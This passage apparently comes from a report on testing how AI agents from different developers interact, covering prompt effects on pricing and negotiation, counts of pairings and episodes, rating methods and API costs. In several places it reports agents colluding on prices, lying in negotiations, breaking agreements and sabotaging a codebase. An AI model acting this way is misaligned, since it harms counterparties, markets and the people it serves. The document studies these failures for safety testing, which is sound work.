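Several experiments keep the model fixed and change only its instructions. The largest effects come from changing the agent's goal. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two sellers set prices repeatedly for up to 1,000 rounds. The researchers told some agents to maximise long-term profit and others to care about immediate profit. The table compares the average price with the competitive level, which is where prices would settle if each seller maximised its profit from a single round.

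| Instructions to the two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both long-term | +22% | +57% |
| One long-term, one short-term | +10% | +36% |
| Both short-term | about 0% | −29% |
| Both long-term, told to avoid collusion | not run | −29% |

A tester who left out the supplier's time horizon could easily mistake collusion for price competition. For GPT-5-mini, one added instruction cut the average price from $2.31 to $1.04, close to the cost of the product. Changing the model's size had much less effect. When a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 replaced one of the two 32-billion-parameter sellers, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level. There were only ten runs for each DeepSeek condition and five for GPT-5-mini, but the gaps are far larger than the variation between runs.

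Less obvious changes to an agent's instructions can matter too. In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 sellers one of two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first ended by repeating that priority, while the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's. The sentence about undercutting added no new information, since agents given either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price usually sells more.

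The same researchers then had two agents bid repeatedly for an item. The bidders made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when they were told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when they were told that higher bids win more often. Both statements are true, and a company could include either in a prompt without thinking of it as a strategic choice.

In bargaining, Liang and Xu varied how patient each agent was told to be. Among the factors they compared, patience explained 90% of the variation in how buyer and seller split the surplus. The model's capability, the buyer's type and who made the first offer explained the other 10%. The choice of model may still matter considerably, because the comparison has no separate share for the provider, and the average buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 40% with OpenAI's models to 70% with Alibaba's. Both agents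 also knew each other's patience, which a real supplier would probably not disclose.

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) compare the effects of prompt and model more directly in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*. They gave six models seven personalities and ran 1,737 price negotiations, counting a sale above the midpoint as a win for the seller. Sellers with an altruistic personality won 15% of the time, and competitive ones won 65%. Sellers' win rates by model ranged from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Personality and model therefore had effects of similar size for sellers. For buyers, the two effects were also similar to each other, but smaller. The models are old, and the range of personalities is probably wider than a tester would meet in practice, because few companies would tell a purchasing agent to be altruistic.

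Prompts written by people who want to win give a more realistic picture of a rival's instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which participants wrote prompts for the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Their agents held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm prompts closed more deals but got less from each, while dominant agents got more. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a study of a market where people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, found that who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves.

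### When instructions matter less

Other experiments found almost no effect. Sadab and colleagues ran 1,049 games among fifteen agents, in which the asking agent raised money either for one person or for a group in crisis. The agents named an individual in 80% of turns when the appeal was for one person and 44% when it was for a group. But the shares of the money handed over were 19.8% and 22.0%, respectively, a difference well within chance. The appeal explained 0.1% of the variation in outcomes, the asking agent's identity 2%, and the identity of the agent holding the money 47%. Without the most extreme agents, the last figure fell to 22%, still about five times the asking agent's share.

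This result doesn't contradict the pricing experiments. The researchers varied the subject of the appeal but not the agent's goal, and only for the side with less influence. Every agent holding money had the same instructions to keep it. If some had been told to be generous, the prompt would presumably have explained much more.

Small changes in wording have had mixed effects. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and found a difference of 0.007 in its measure of cooperation, too small to distinguish from zero. But when *MEMO* (2026) ran a tournament between six models in a simplified form of poker, switching between five nearly equivalent prompts often changed which of two models came out ahead. A tester can't assume that wording is harmless, though a change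 of goal is more likely to cause a large error.

Models also differ in how far they follow the prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that Claude kept contributing to a shared fund even when told to be selfish, while GPT-4o complied. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues asked eight models to divide $10 with a stranger under eight system prompts, including long ones from DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts made Google's and OpenAI's models more generous, while Claude stayed close to an even split under all eight. The product prompts came from an unofficial online collection and may not match what the companies used, but this doesn't affect the comparison between models.

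Statisticians call it an interaction when a prompt's effect depends on the model. An average across models can hide it completely. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) varied the size of the payoffs in a cooperation game. The cooperation rate of xAI's Grok 4.20 in English varied by 85.5 percentage points across payoffs, while that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Arabic varied by 8 points. The combination of model and payoff explained several times as much of the variation as payoff alone.

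### Testing across a set of plausible prompts

Since the tester can't know the supplier's prompt, testing each model with only one prompt is not enough. A better test runs every model with each of several prompts that a real supplier might have written.

The prompts should differ mainly in what they ask for, such as the time horizon, the lowest acceptable price and how much the supplier values future orders. The tester can take other details from *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated negotiations with landlords, insurers and others. Its agents have a price at which they accept automatically, a limit they must never go below, and memory that mixes useful facts with sensitive ones. In 47% of situations, the instructions forbid the agent from mentioning a specific fact that would be tempting to use. The tester could show drafts to purchasing staff, who would notice a prompt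 that no supplier would use.

The buyer's prompt varies as well. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) gave each of two players a collective, neutral or selfish prompt and ran 100 games of each of the nine combinations, or 900 games for a single pair of models. Each additional prompt adds more combinations. A tester who mainly wants to compare rival sellers can keep the buyer fixed. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* includes an automatic check that the agent under test gets a character-for-character identical prompt while the other side's tactics change.

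In the following example, which uses invented numbers, developer A's buying agent negotiates with selling agents that run on models from developers B and C. The tester runs 100 episodes for each combination and counts how often the seller breaks an agreement.

| Model behind the seller | "Protect the relationship" | "Maximise this quarter's profit" | "Clear the stock by Friday" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
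| B's | 4% | 30% | 14% | 16% |
| C's | 12% | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| Average | 8% | 24% | 13% | 15% |

C's model breaks three times as many agreements as B's with the relationship prompt, but B's model is clearly worse with the profit prompt. Two testers who used different prompts could therefore publish opposite rankings even if both reported their data correctly.

To separate the effects, the tester starts from the overall average of 15%. B's model is 1 point above it and C's is 1 point below. The prompts are 7 points below, 9 above and 2 below. If the two effects simply added up, B's model with the relationship prompt would break 15 + 1 − 7 = 9% of its agreements. It actually breaks 4%, so the interaction is −5 points. The tester then squares each effect and adds up the squares over the six cells:

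- model: 6 × 1² = 6
- prompt: 2 × (7² + 9² + 2²) = 268
- interaction: 4 × 5² = 100, as it is 5 points in four cells and zero in the other two

The total variation is 374, of which the prompt accounts for 72%, the interaction between prompt and model for 27%, and the model alone for less than 2%. The choice of model still matters a lot once the prompt is known.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how prompts affect benchmark scores, suggests two simpler measures. One is the spread of each model's results across prompts, which is almost four times as large for B's model as for C's. The other is how well the rankings agree from prompt to prompt, which averages −0.33 here on a scale where 1 means every prompt gives the same order.

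Some of the variation between cells is chance. With 100 episodes in each cell, the gap between 14% and 12% could easily be chance, and each of the two larger gaps would arise by chance about one time in 25. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they typically needed 100 to 200 negotiations per agent before the same prompt won consistently. Repeating each combination also lets the tester estimate the chance variation and subtract it. Sadab and colleagues did this with a crossed random-effects model, a standard method that treats the agents as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much outcomes vary with each side. Their pairs met four or six times in each role, and they found that particular match-ups explained only about 3% of the variation. A cross-developer test could add the prompt as another factor, although a tester could not learn much from three prompts about all the prompts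 that suppliers might write.

The overall averages in the table also weight the three prompts equally, but nobody knows how often suppliers use each one. If 80% of suppliers used the relationship prompt and 10% used each of the others, the expected rate would be 7.6% for B's model and 12.6% for C's, and B's would be the safer choice. The tester should therefore publish the results for each prompt, so that a manufacturer who knows its supplier can use the relevant column. A manufacturer who doesn't might prefer C's model because its worst result is 18%, compared with 30% for B's. However, a real supplier could have written a prompt that produces worse results than any in the test.

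### Testing the finished product

A tester can avoid guessing the rival agent's instructions by negotiating with the supplier's actual agent. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, gives agents from different companies a common way to do this. The supplier publishes an "agent card", a short file that describes what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The buying agent sends the supplier's agent a task. The two then exchange messages and files until the task is finished, and neither has to reveal its prompt, memory or tools.

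The test includes the supplier's real instructions, software and approval rules, but the tester can't vary any of them to find out why a negotiation failed. If the selling agent remembers that the same buyer walked away yesterday, today's negotiation isn't an independent trial. The tester could see in the log that the seller raised its price at the last minute, but not whether a rule, a human manager or the model caused the increase.

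Agents already in use also deal with real people. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists examples including Pine AI, which disputes customers' bills by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability. A thousand test calls would waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. In the valve example, a test order could reserve stock that another customer needs, and a test in which the buyer deliberately breaks its agreements could cost the supplier money. The tester needs the supplier's consent, and preferably a copy of the agent with imaginary stock that can be reset. But the supplier would then know about the test and could make the copy behave better than the original.

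A few negotiations with the finished agent are most useful as a check on the invented prompts. Thirty episodes are too few to measure rare failures. If an agent breaks 4% of its agreements, thirty episodes have a 29% chance of including no broken agreement. But thirty episodes would show how high the agent starts and how quickly it concedes. If it concedes faster than either model did with any of the tester's prompts, the set of prompts is missing something important.

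### Why companies keep prompts secret, and who could see them

Developers keep an agent's instructions secret partly for security, since people who can read the rules can look for ways around them. This concern has some merit, but Anthropic and xAI publish much of the instructions for their chat apps, which suggests that the risk is manageable for general instructions.

The prompt's commercial value is a stronger reason for secrecy, particularly for the business deploying the agent. A good prompt may take months to develop, and competitors could copy it in minutes. A negotiating agent's prompt may also contain the lowest price its owner will accept, and a buyer who learned that figure would have no reason to pay more. Disclosure also raises a legal concern. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises companies to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators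 could treat the disclosure as a way of colluding with competitors.

These objections all concern publishing the prompt, and they are much weaker against showing it to one trusted tester. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model, which goes to the EU's AI Office and not to the public. However, this commitment covers only the model developer's own prompt, so a supplier that builds a selling agent on the model has no such duty.

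A supplier could make a similar arrangement privately by giving the tester its prompt with the real prices replaced by invented ones. This would hide the most valuable numbers but keep the goals and rules that shape the agent's behaviour. The tester would run that prompt alongside the invented prompts and publish only the results. Other testers could then see how close the results from the invented prompts came to those from a real one.

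## How many pairings are there, and how few can be tested?

Ten AI models, two from each of five developers, form 55 pairings, counting each model paired with itself. Five plausible system prompts for each model raise the number to 1,275. A tester needs hundreds of episodes per pairing to learn much about rare failures. Nobody is likely to run them all, so a practical test has to leave out most pairings and make assumptions about how they would have gone.

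### Counting the combinations

With n agents, there are n self-pairings and n(n − 1)/2 pairings of two different agents, or n(n + 1)/2 in total. For ten models, that is 10 + 45 = 55. Five of the 45 pairings of different models join two from the same developer, so 40 are cross-developer.

If the agents have different roles, such as buyer and seller, any of the n agents can take either role. That gives n² pairings, or 100 for ten agents, of which 80 are between agents from different developers.

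Markets and codebases often bring together more than two agents, some of which may be copies of the same model. With n models to choose from, the number of possible groups of k agents is C(n + k − 1, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is because each group can be drawn as a row of k agents and n − 1 dividers, which separate copies of one model from copies of the next. For groups of five from ten models, the row has 5 + 9 = 14 places, and the five agents can be placed in C(14, 5) = 2,002 ways. If five developers each made two of the models, only 30 of these groups come from a single developer.

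The order in which agents act can also matter. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the arrangement of agents affects safety, reports that reordering the agents in a system built on a small Llama model changed its approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. Ten models can fill five places in a sequence in 10⁵ = 100,000 ways.

With five system prompts per model, the ten models become 50 agents. These form 50 × 51/2 = 1,275 pairings (1,000 of them cross-developer), or 2,500 if it matters which agent takes which role, and about 3.2 million groups of five. Varying what the agents know about each other could increase the count again. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that one sentence about which group its peers belonged to changed how far a model went along with their answers, even when the group was meaningless. Running every pairing both with and without naming the partner's developer doubles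 the number of runs.

### How many episodes each pairing needs

Suppose a pairing fails in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at 299 episodes (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). A tester therefore needs about 300 episodes without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. To support the 1% claim with one failure in the data, the tester would have needed to plan for 473 episodes.

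Comparing two pairings takes more. The usual formula for the number of episodes in each is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For failure rates of 5% and 10%, N is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.0025, or about 430.

| What the tester covers | Combinations | Episodes at 300 each | Episodes at 430 each |
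|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models | 55 | 16,500 | 23,650 |
| Ten models with roles | 100 | 30,000 | 43,000 |
| Fifty agents (five prompts per model) | 1,275 | 382,500 | 548,250 |
| Fifty agents with roles | 2,500 | 750,000 | 1,075,000 |
| Groups of five from ten models | 2,002 | 600,600 | 860,860 |

These totals are too low if the tester wants to make a claim about all the pairings together. If all 55 pairings failed exactly 1% of the time, two or three of them would produce 299 clean episodes by luck. To be 95% confident that all 55 fail less than 1% of the time, the tester needs 697 clean episodes from each, or 38,335 in total.

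### Why a new release reopens old results

The outcome of an episode depends on both agents, so when a developer replaces a model, every combination that included the old one has to be tested again. Replacing one of the ten models means retesting 10 of the 55 pairings, 19 of the 100 combinations with roles, or 715 of the 2,002 groups of five. With five prompts per model, it means retesting 240 of the 1,275 pairings, which takes 72,000 episodes at 300 per pairing. If developers replaced every model twice a year, keeping the results current would take 1.44 million episodes a year, almost four times as many as the original test.

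A new scaffold has the same effect. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, where Google DeepMind and Kaggle have 39 models from four developers play ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. When the team updated the scaffold for eight models, it entered them again as new competitors and ran 34,725 new episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 rating points, which would raise its chance of winning an even contest to about 64%. The team could still reuse 28,573 old episodes among 15 unchanged models, none of which moved more than one place relative to the others as 16 new models joined.

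### Testing everyone against the same few partners

The simplest way to reduce the number of pairings is to choose a fixed panel of reference agents and test every other agent against it. With a panel of five, 50 agents need 250 pairings instead of 1,275, and a new model with five prompts adds 25 instead of 240. Developers don't need to give each other access, because each one tests only against the panel.

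This assumes that agents compatible with the panel are also compatible with each other. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not always true. Suppose agents are points on a page, and two agents are compatible if they are at most 1 cm apart. Two agents on opposite sides of a reference agent can each be 1 cm from it, and so compatible with it, but 2 cm from each other, and so incompatible.

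The researchers also simulated warehouse robots that differed only in which of eight nearby squares, if occupied by another robot, made them stop. Of the 256 possible designs, 38 worked with copies of themselves. But no more than five designs could be mixed in every combination without collisions or deadlocks. Some robots gave way to the left and others to the right, and mixing the two kinds always caused collisions.

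A better panel can solve this by holding every agent to one convention. In the warehouse, one robot belonged to six compatible sets, so passing a test with it proved little. When the researchers added a second, carefully chosen robot to the panel, only one set, of five robots, remained, and every robot that passed with both was compatible with the others. A different second robot left two possible sets. In the valve negotiations, a panel of sellers that always write the total price would pass only buyers that read it as a total. The panel then works as a technical standard, which is useful if developers accept it, but testing with it reveals little about agents already in use that follow another convention.

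Li and colleagues also found that a pass-or-fail result can give too little information. In their example of cars braking in a line, measuring how close each car came to a collision let them set a stricter rule that guaranteed safety among all the cars that passed. A tester with a panel of negotiating agents should likewise record how each deal was reached, including near misses.

A panel can also distort rankings. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of a chess model, rated several models by their results against the same chess engine, Stockfish. One version of CHSM8 was rated 1890, below two rivals at 2001 and 2021, yet it beat both in direct matches, with 57.5% and 56.1% of the points. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) found a milder effect. A new training method still beat a standard one, but by less, when a copy of the trained agent replaced the fixed partner. Developers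 could also train their agents to do well with a published panel, so a tester would need to keep some partners secret or replace them regularly.

### Balanced designs

A tester can also spread a smaller number of encounters evenly, instead of using the same partners for everyone. One such plan, called a balanced incomplete block design, puts agents into small groups so that every two agents meet equally often. For ten models in groups of five, 18 well-chosen groups are enough for each model to appear in nine groups and meet every other model in four of them. Ten models can form 252 different groups of five, so the design leaves out 93% of them.

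Such a design would suit Vending-Bench Arena, where all the sellers compete at once. Andon Labs could use it to vary the line-up, record which model broke a promise to which, and estimate how each model treats each rival.

The design assumes that effects between pairs explain most of what happens in a group. It can miss a failure that needs four particular models together, because its 18 groups of five leave at least 120 of the 210 possible sets of four untested. This omission could matter because some price-fixing agreements might survive only when every seller in a market joins.

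A tester of two-agent interactions can leave gaps in a similar way by pairing each of ten models with four opponents instead of nine. That takes 20 mixed pairings instead of 45, but the tester then needs a way to predict the results of the other 25.

### Rating models and the results they cannot represent

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for such incomplete comparisons in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, each agent has one strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time. The model predicts that A beats C 75% of the time, even if the two have never been tested against each other. For ten agents, the tester has to estimate only nine relative strengths instead of 45 results. The Elo ratings used in chess use the same idea.

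The model predicts poorly when results form a loop. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. From the first two results, the model predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. Adding the results between A and C doesn't help much, because the model then gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pairing, which is off by 20 points each time.

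Even without loops, two agents with similar overall ratings can perform very differently in particular games. In Game Arena's first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had overall ratings of 247 and 243. In their matches across four board games, Opus 5 won 54, drew one and lost 13. GPT-5.6 Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches, and it won eight and lost two of their 22 bargaining matches.

Ratings still predict individual results well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo often predicted real games better than more complex models, even when the data broke the Bradley–Terry assumptions. The complex models did better once each player had played many games, since a model that allows for exceptions to the ratings needs enough data to tell them from luck. With few episodes per pairing, a simple rating is a reasonable choice for ranking agents.

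Negotiations rarely have a clear winner, but the method can be adapted. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) rated 13 models by the share of the surplus each obtained, correcting for who spoke first and for any advantage of a role. They ran six episodes for each ordered pairing in each of three scenarios, or 936 episodes per scenario. Pooling the episodes gave usable rankings, but six episodes of one pairing without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 39%.

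The main safety problem with these ratings is that they measure which agent does better, while some of the worst outcomes hurt both sides. In the earlier payment-field example, A's agents and B's agents made valid contracts only with agents from the same developer, so the failure rate was 0% for self-pairings and 100% for mixed ones. If a tester scored each agent on how often its deals fail and added the two scores to predict a pairing's failure rate, the prediction would be 50% for all four combinations, because both agents fail in half of their pairings.

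### Spending episodes where the answer is uncertain

A tester can also decide which pairings to run as the results come in. Game Arena's scheduler starts with a target for each ordered pairing, usually 20 episodes. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far and calculates a confidence level for which AI model is stronger. The target stays the same up to 95% confidence, then falls slowly at first and steeply after that. A target of 100 episodes drops to 78 at 98% confidence and 48 at 99%. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again.

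Plomecka and colleagues report that this took 147,015 episodes instead of 384,200, or 62% fewer. Closely matched models played almost their full quota, while pairs more than 500 rating points apart played about 15% of it. They also tested the method on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 games. With 1,462 of those games, the scheduler produced the same top five every time, whereas spreading the same number of games evenly did so 55% of the time. Adding 16 new models to Game Arena took 63% fewer episodes than a full schedule would have.

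However, a scheduler designed to rank models can stop too early for a safety test. In Game Arena, pairings with a rating gap of at least 400 points in a particular game got about seven episodes on average. If such a pairing had a 5% chance of some serious failure in each episode, seven episodes would have only a 30% chance of revealing it. A strong negotiator might also exploit a weak one in these lopsided pairings. In the two team games, each team consisted of copies of one model, so the results don't show whether different developers' agents can work together.

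A safety tester could instead run more episodes on pairings whose failure rate is uncertain. If a pairing fails five times in its first 20 episodes, the tester can stop, because its failure rate is almost certainly above 1%. But a pairing without failures still needs about 300 episodes to support the conclusion that its rate is below 1%, so adaptive testing saves the fewest episodes when the agents are safe.

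*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for choosing which task and which two agents to test next. Elo reliably reduced ranking errors, and a newer method called Soft Condorcet Optimization did better on data from Atari games. When agent rankings differed greatly between tasks, choosing a set of tasks that represented the different rankings helped. But the Atari agents played separately and were compared side by side. It is less certain how well these methods would work for agents that interact, because a partner can change the result.

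### Rankings that allow for loops

Game theory offers rankings that don't force every agent onto one scale. David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed one such method, Nash averaging, in 2018. Two imaginary players each choose an agent, and the payoff depends on how often one agent beats the other. The method finds a mix of agents that neither player could improve on, then scores every agent by its results against that mix. If three agents beat one another in a perfect loop, the mix contains one third of each, and all three get the same score.

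Nash averaging also prevents a developer from changing the rankings by entering the same model twice. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. Each wins half its matches. If C's developer adds an identical copy of C, B wins two of its three matches and A wins only one, although no agent has improved. Nash averaging splits C's third of the mix between the two copies and leaves the scores equal. This matters because developers release many similar models. But *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the full guarantee holds only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so it doesn't cover most trade.

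Alpha-rank, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019, can handle games with more players and games in which players share interests. It models a population of agents in which more successful types gradually replace others, and ranks each type by the share of time it dominates in the long run. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) used it alongside Elo because Elo cannot represent loops.

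Both methods need the results of the pairings as input, so they don't reduce testing much, though Lanctot and colleagues adapted Nash averaging to choose which pairings to sample. The rankings can also draw attention away from agents that matter in practice. An agent that loses to every other agent would have little or no weight in the mix, even if thousands of companies use it and it fails dangerously.

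### Drawing unfamiliar partners at random

Some tests are meant to measure how an agent behaves with partners in general. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, lets agents learn together and then places them among background agents they have never encountered. An agent whose habits work only with its training partners should do worse there.

A tester can avoid testing every pairing by running 299 episodes with each agent, drawing a partner at random from the other agents each time. If no episode fails, the agent's average failure rate across the other agents is below 1% with 95% confidence. For 50 agents, this takes 14,950 episodes, compared with 382,500 for testing every pairing.

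An agent with a low average failure rate can still fail often with one partner. If an agent fails in a fifth of its episodes with one partner out of 50 and never with the others, its average failure rate is 0.4%. The tester then has a 30% chance of seeing no failure in 299 episodes. The result also covers only partners like those in the pool, which can't include next year's models.

Unfamiliar partners seem to hurt language models' performance more in some tasks than in others. In the card game Hanabi, older agents trained with copies of themselves did much worse with other partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* found no comparable drop in mixed teams of language models, though it calls this evidence preliminary. *GPTNT* (2026) tested all pairings of several models in a game where one player guides another in defusing a bomb. On average, models spent more of the game communicating when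 their partner was a different model. An agent's behaviour with copies of itself can therefore be a poor guide to even basic behaviour with other models, such as how much it communicates.

### Measuring one agent at a time

Researchers in cooperative AI have proposed a more ambitious way to reduce the number of pairings to test, by measuring properties of individual agents that predict how their interactions will go. Candidates include whether an agent keeps commitments even against its own interests, whether it can tell who is trustworthy, how easily others can exploit it, and whether it follows the norms around it. Experiments first establish how a property affects interactions, and testers then measure how strongly each agent has it.

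Measuring five properties of each agent takes 250 measurements for 50 agents and 2,500 for 500 agents, while the number of pairings grows from 1,275 to 125,250. A tester can also measure each property in several situations, which makes the result less dependent on one artificial game. A few interaction tests would then check the predictions.

A useful measurement may still require several partners. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that in a group of copies, an agent that responds to the stakes can look the same as one that follows a fixed rule. The study therefore pairs models with fixed partners whose behaviour it controls, and calculates the best response to each partner.

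Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ask a model to describe a strategy for a game and then turn it into code. They can run the code against every possible history of its opponents' moves and simulate hundreds of agents. If rival developers' models wrote strategies for the same game, a tester could run every pairing with very little compute. But the code covers only games with a few fixed moves, and the live agent might behave differently once a partner starts to argue with it.

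The evidence that such measurements predict interactions is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that models that lied more than their opponents got more of the surplus, but the effect was modest, at 1.9 percentage points for a typical (one standard deviation) difference in lying. They also measured lying in the same negotiations whose results they were trying to explain. A stronger test would measure lying in one setting and use it to predict results in another.

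*Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted a mathematical model to groups of agents that discussed yes-or-no questions. The model roughly predicted how groups would behave on new questions and in new communication networks. The study covered more than 10,000 simulated groups but left communities of different language models to future work.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a game in which an agent can give up some of its own reward to look for a danger that threatens another agent, and then warn it. The team succeeds only if every agent makes the right final choice. Malenfant first tested single agents with scripted partners, varying how much reward an agent gave up to look and its share of the team's reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when its share was just below the break-even point, and always looked when it was just above. In live games, Sol looked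 98.9% of the time when it had to give up a moderate amount of reward, and 4.4% of the time when it had to give up the largest amount. The scripted test was a good guide to how Sol would react to incentives in a team.

Claude Fable 5 was harder to predict. With scripted partners, it paid a fee to look for the danger in 97.9% of the cases where looking lowered its own payoff. In live games, it looked only 55.6% of the time when there was no fee, and never at the highest fee. The two set-ups also divided the rewards differently, so the change of partner may not explain the whole gap. But a tester who had measured willingness to help only with scripted partners would have expected much more help than the live teams received.

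Some researchers object that certain failures arise from the interaction between agents, so a list of each agent's properties cannot replace a test of the whole system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such failures often appear only after many rounds, so testers should assemble the agents as they will actually run.

The objection is strongest for failures that build up through a long exchange, such as the escalating sabotage in Anthropic's codebase experiment. It is weaker for failures caused by clashing conventions. Neither warehouse robot is faulty on its own, but the side each gives way to is a property of that robot, so a tester who had recorded it for both could have predicted the collision. The tester would first have to know that this property mattered, and might learn that only by seeing two robots collide. Measuring properties is therefore better suited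 to extending the findings of interaction tests than to replacing the tests.

### Choosing pairings by market share or harm

A tester with a limited budget could start with the encounters that happen most often. Suppose five developers supply 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of all agents, and the agents meet at random. The two largest developers' agents meet each other in 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 24% of all encounters, and the two smallest developers' agents in 1%. The five most common of the ten cross-developer pairings make up 83% of cross-developer encounters.

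A rare combination can still produce many failures. With a million encounters a day, the rarest combination occurs 10,000 times. If it fails 5% of the time, it produces 500 failures a day. The most common combination occurs 240,000 times, but if it fails 0.1% of the time, it produces only 240 failures. A tester who chose combinations by market share would study the most common one and never test the rarest, which produces more failures.

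Overall market shares could be a poor guide to which pairings are common, because real agents don't meet at random. One developer's agents might do most of the buying in an industry and another's most of the selling. Developers and marketplaces know more about which agents meet, but they have commercial reasons to keep that information private.

Choosing by severity means prioritizing encounters where a failure would do the most harm, such as those between agents that can move large sums or change shared servers. These can include agents with tiny market shares. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, the dangerous combination included an old, weak model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. An attacker might use such a model even though few companies would choose it for ordinary work.

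Testers using this approach can only prioritize harms they have thought of. Rewriting server software doesn't sound dangerous, but that task led to sabotage in Anthropic's codebase experiment. Market share and severity are both sensible ways to allocate most episodes, but the tester should keep some for pairings that would not be chosen on either basis. If 299 episodes drawn at random from those pairings produce no failures, their average failure rate is probably below 1%. If an episode does fail, its pairing deserves a full test.

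## What do rate limits and token prices do to a test?

A tester has to pay for each pairing and stay within each company's usage limits. Long interactions are expensive because the model processes the whole conversation again for every reply. At June 2026 prices, 300 conversations of 100 messages for each of 55 pairings would have cost about $450,000. Lower prices and a billing feature called caching can cut that to about $61,000. Usage limits also delay replies, and a tester can mistake a delay for an agent's decision.

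### How the caps work

Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate caps on requests, input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes). OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives a single figure for tokens. The table shows the standard limits in November 2026 for Anthropic's Fable models and OpenAI's Astra models, each company's most capable models.

| Company and tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
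|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | $500 |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $1,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | Same limit | $500 |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | Same limit | $5,000 |
| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 | Same limit | $200,000 |

OpenAI automatically moves customers to a higher tier when their total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500. Anthropic assigns tiers based on usage history and account standing, and may start new customers below the lowest tier in the table.

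Google's *Rate limits* describes caps on requests and input tokens per minute and on requests per day, but customers can see the figures for each model only in their own accounts. Google also limits spending in any ten-minute period to $10, $50 or $200, depending on the tier. The top tier requires $1,000 of past spending and a 30-day wait, so a new tester can't pay to reach it immediately.

Rate limits cover a whole organisation or project, so if a university department shares one account, a colleague's unrelated job can slow down the test. Anthropic lets customers prevent this by dividing an account into workspaces with their own caps. Opening extra accounts to get more capacity would break the contract terms against evading limits.

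### Why long conversations are expensive

A model reached through an API normally keeps no memory between requests, so the scaffold sends the conversation again each time. Suppose every message has m tokens. The agent that writes the first message has no history to read. The second message requires m tokens of input, the third 2m, and the Nth (N − 1)m. The total for both agents is

m × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = m·N(N − 1)/2

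An agent rereads all the earlier messages before writing each new one, so doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the total input. With 100 messages of 500 tokens each, the agents read 500 × 100 × 99/2 = 2.475 million tokens and write only 50,000.

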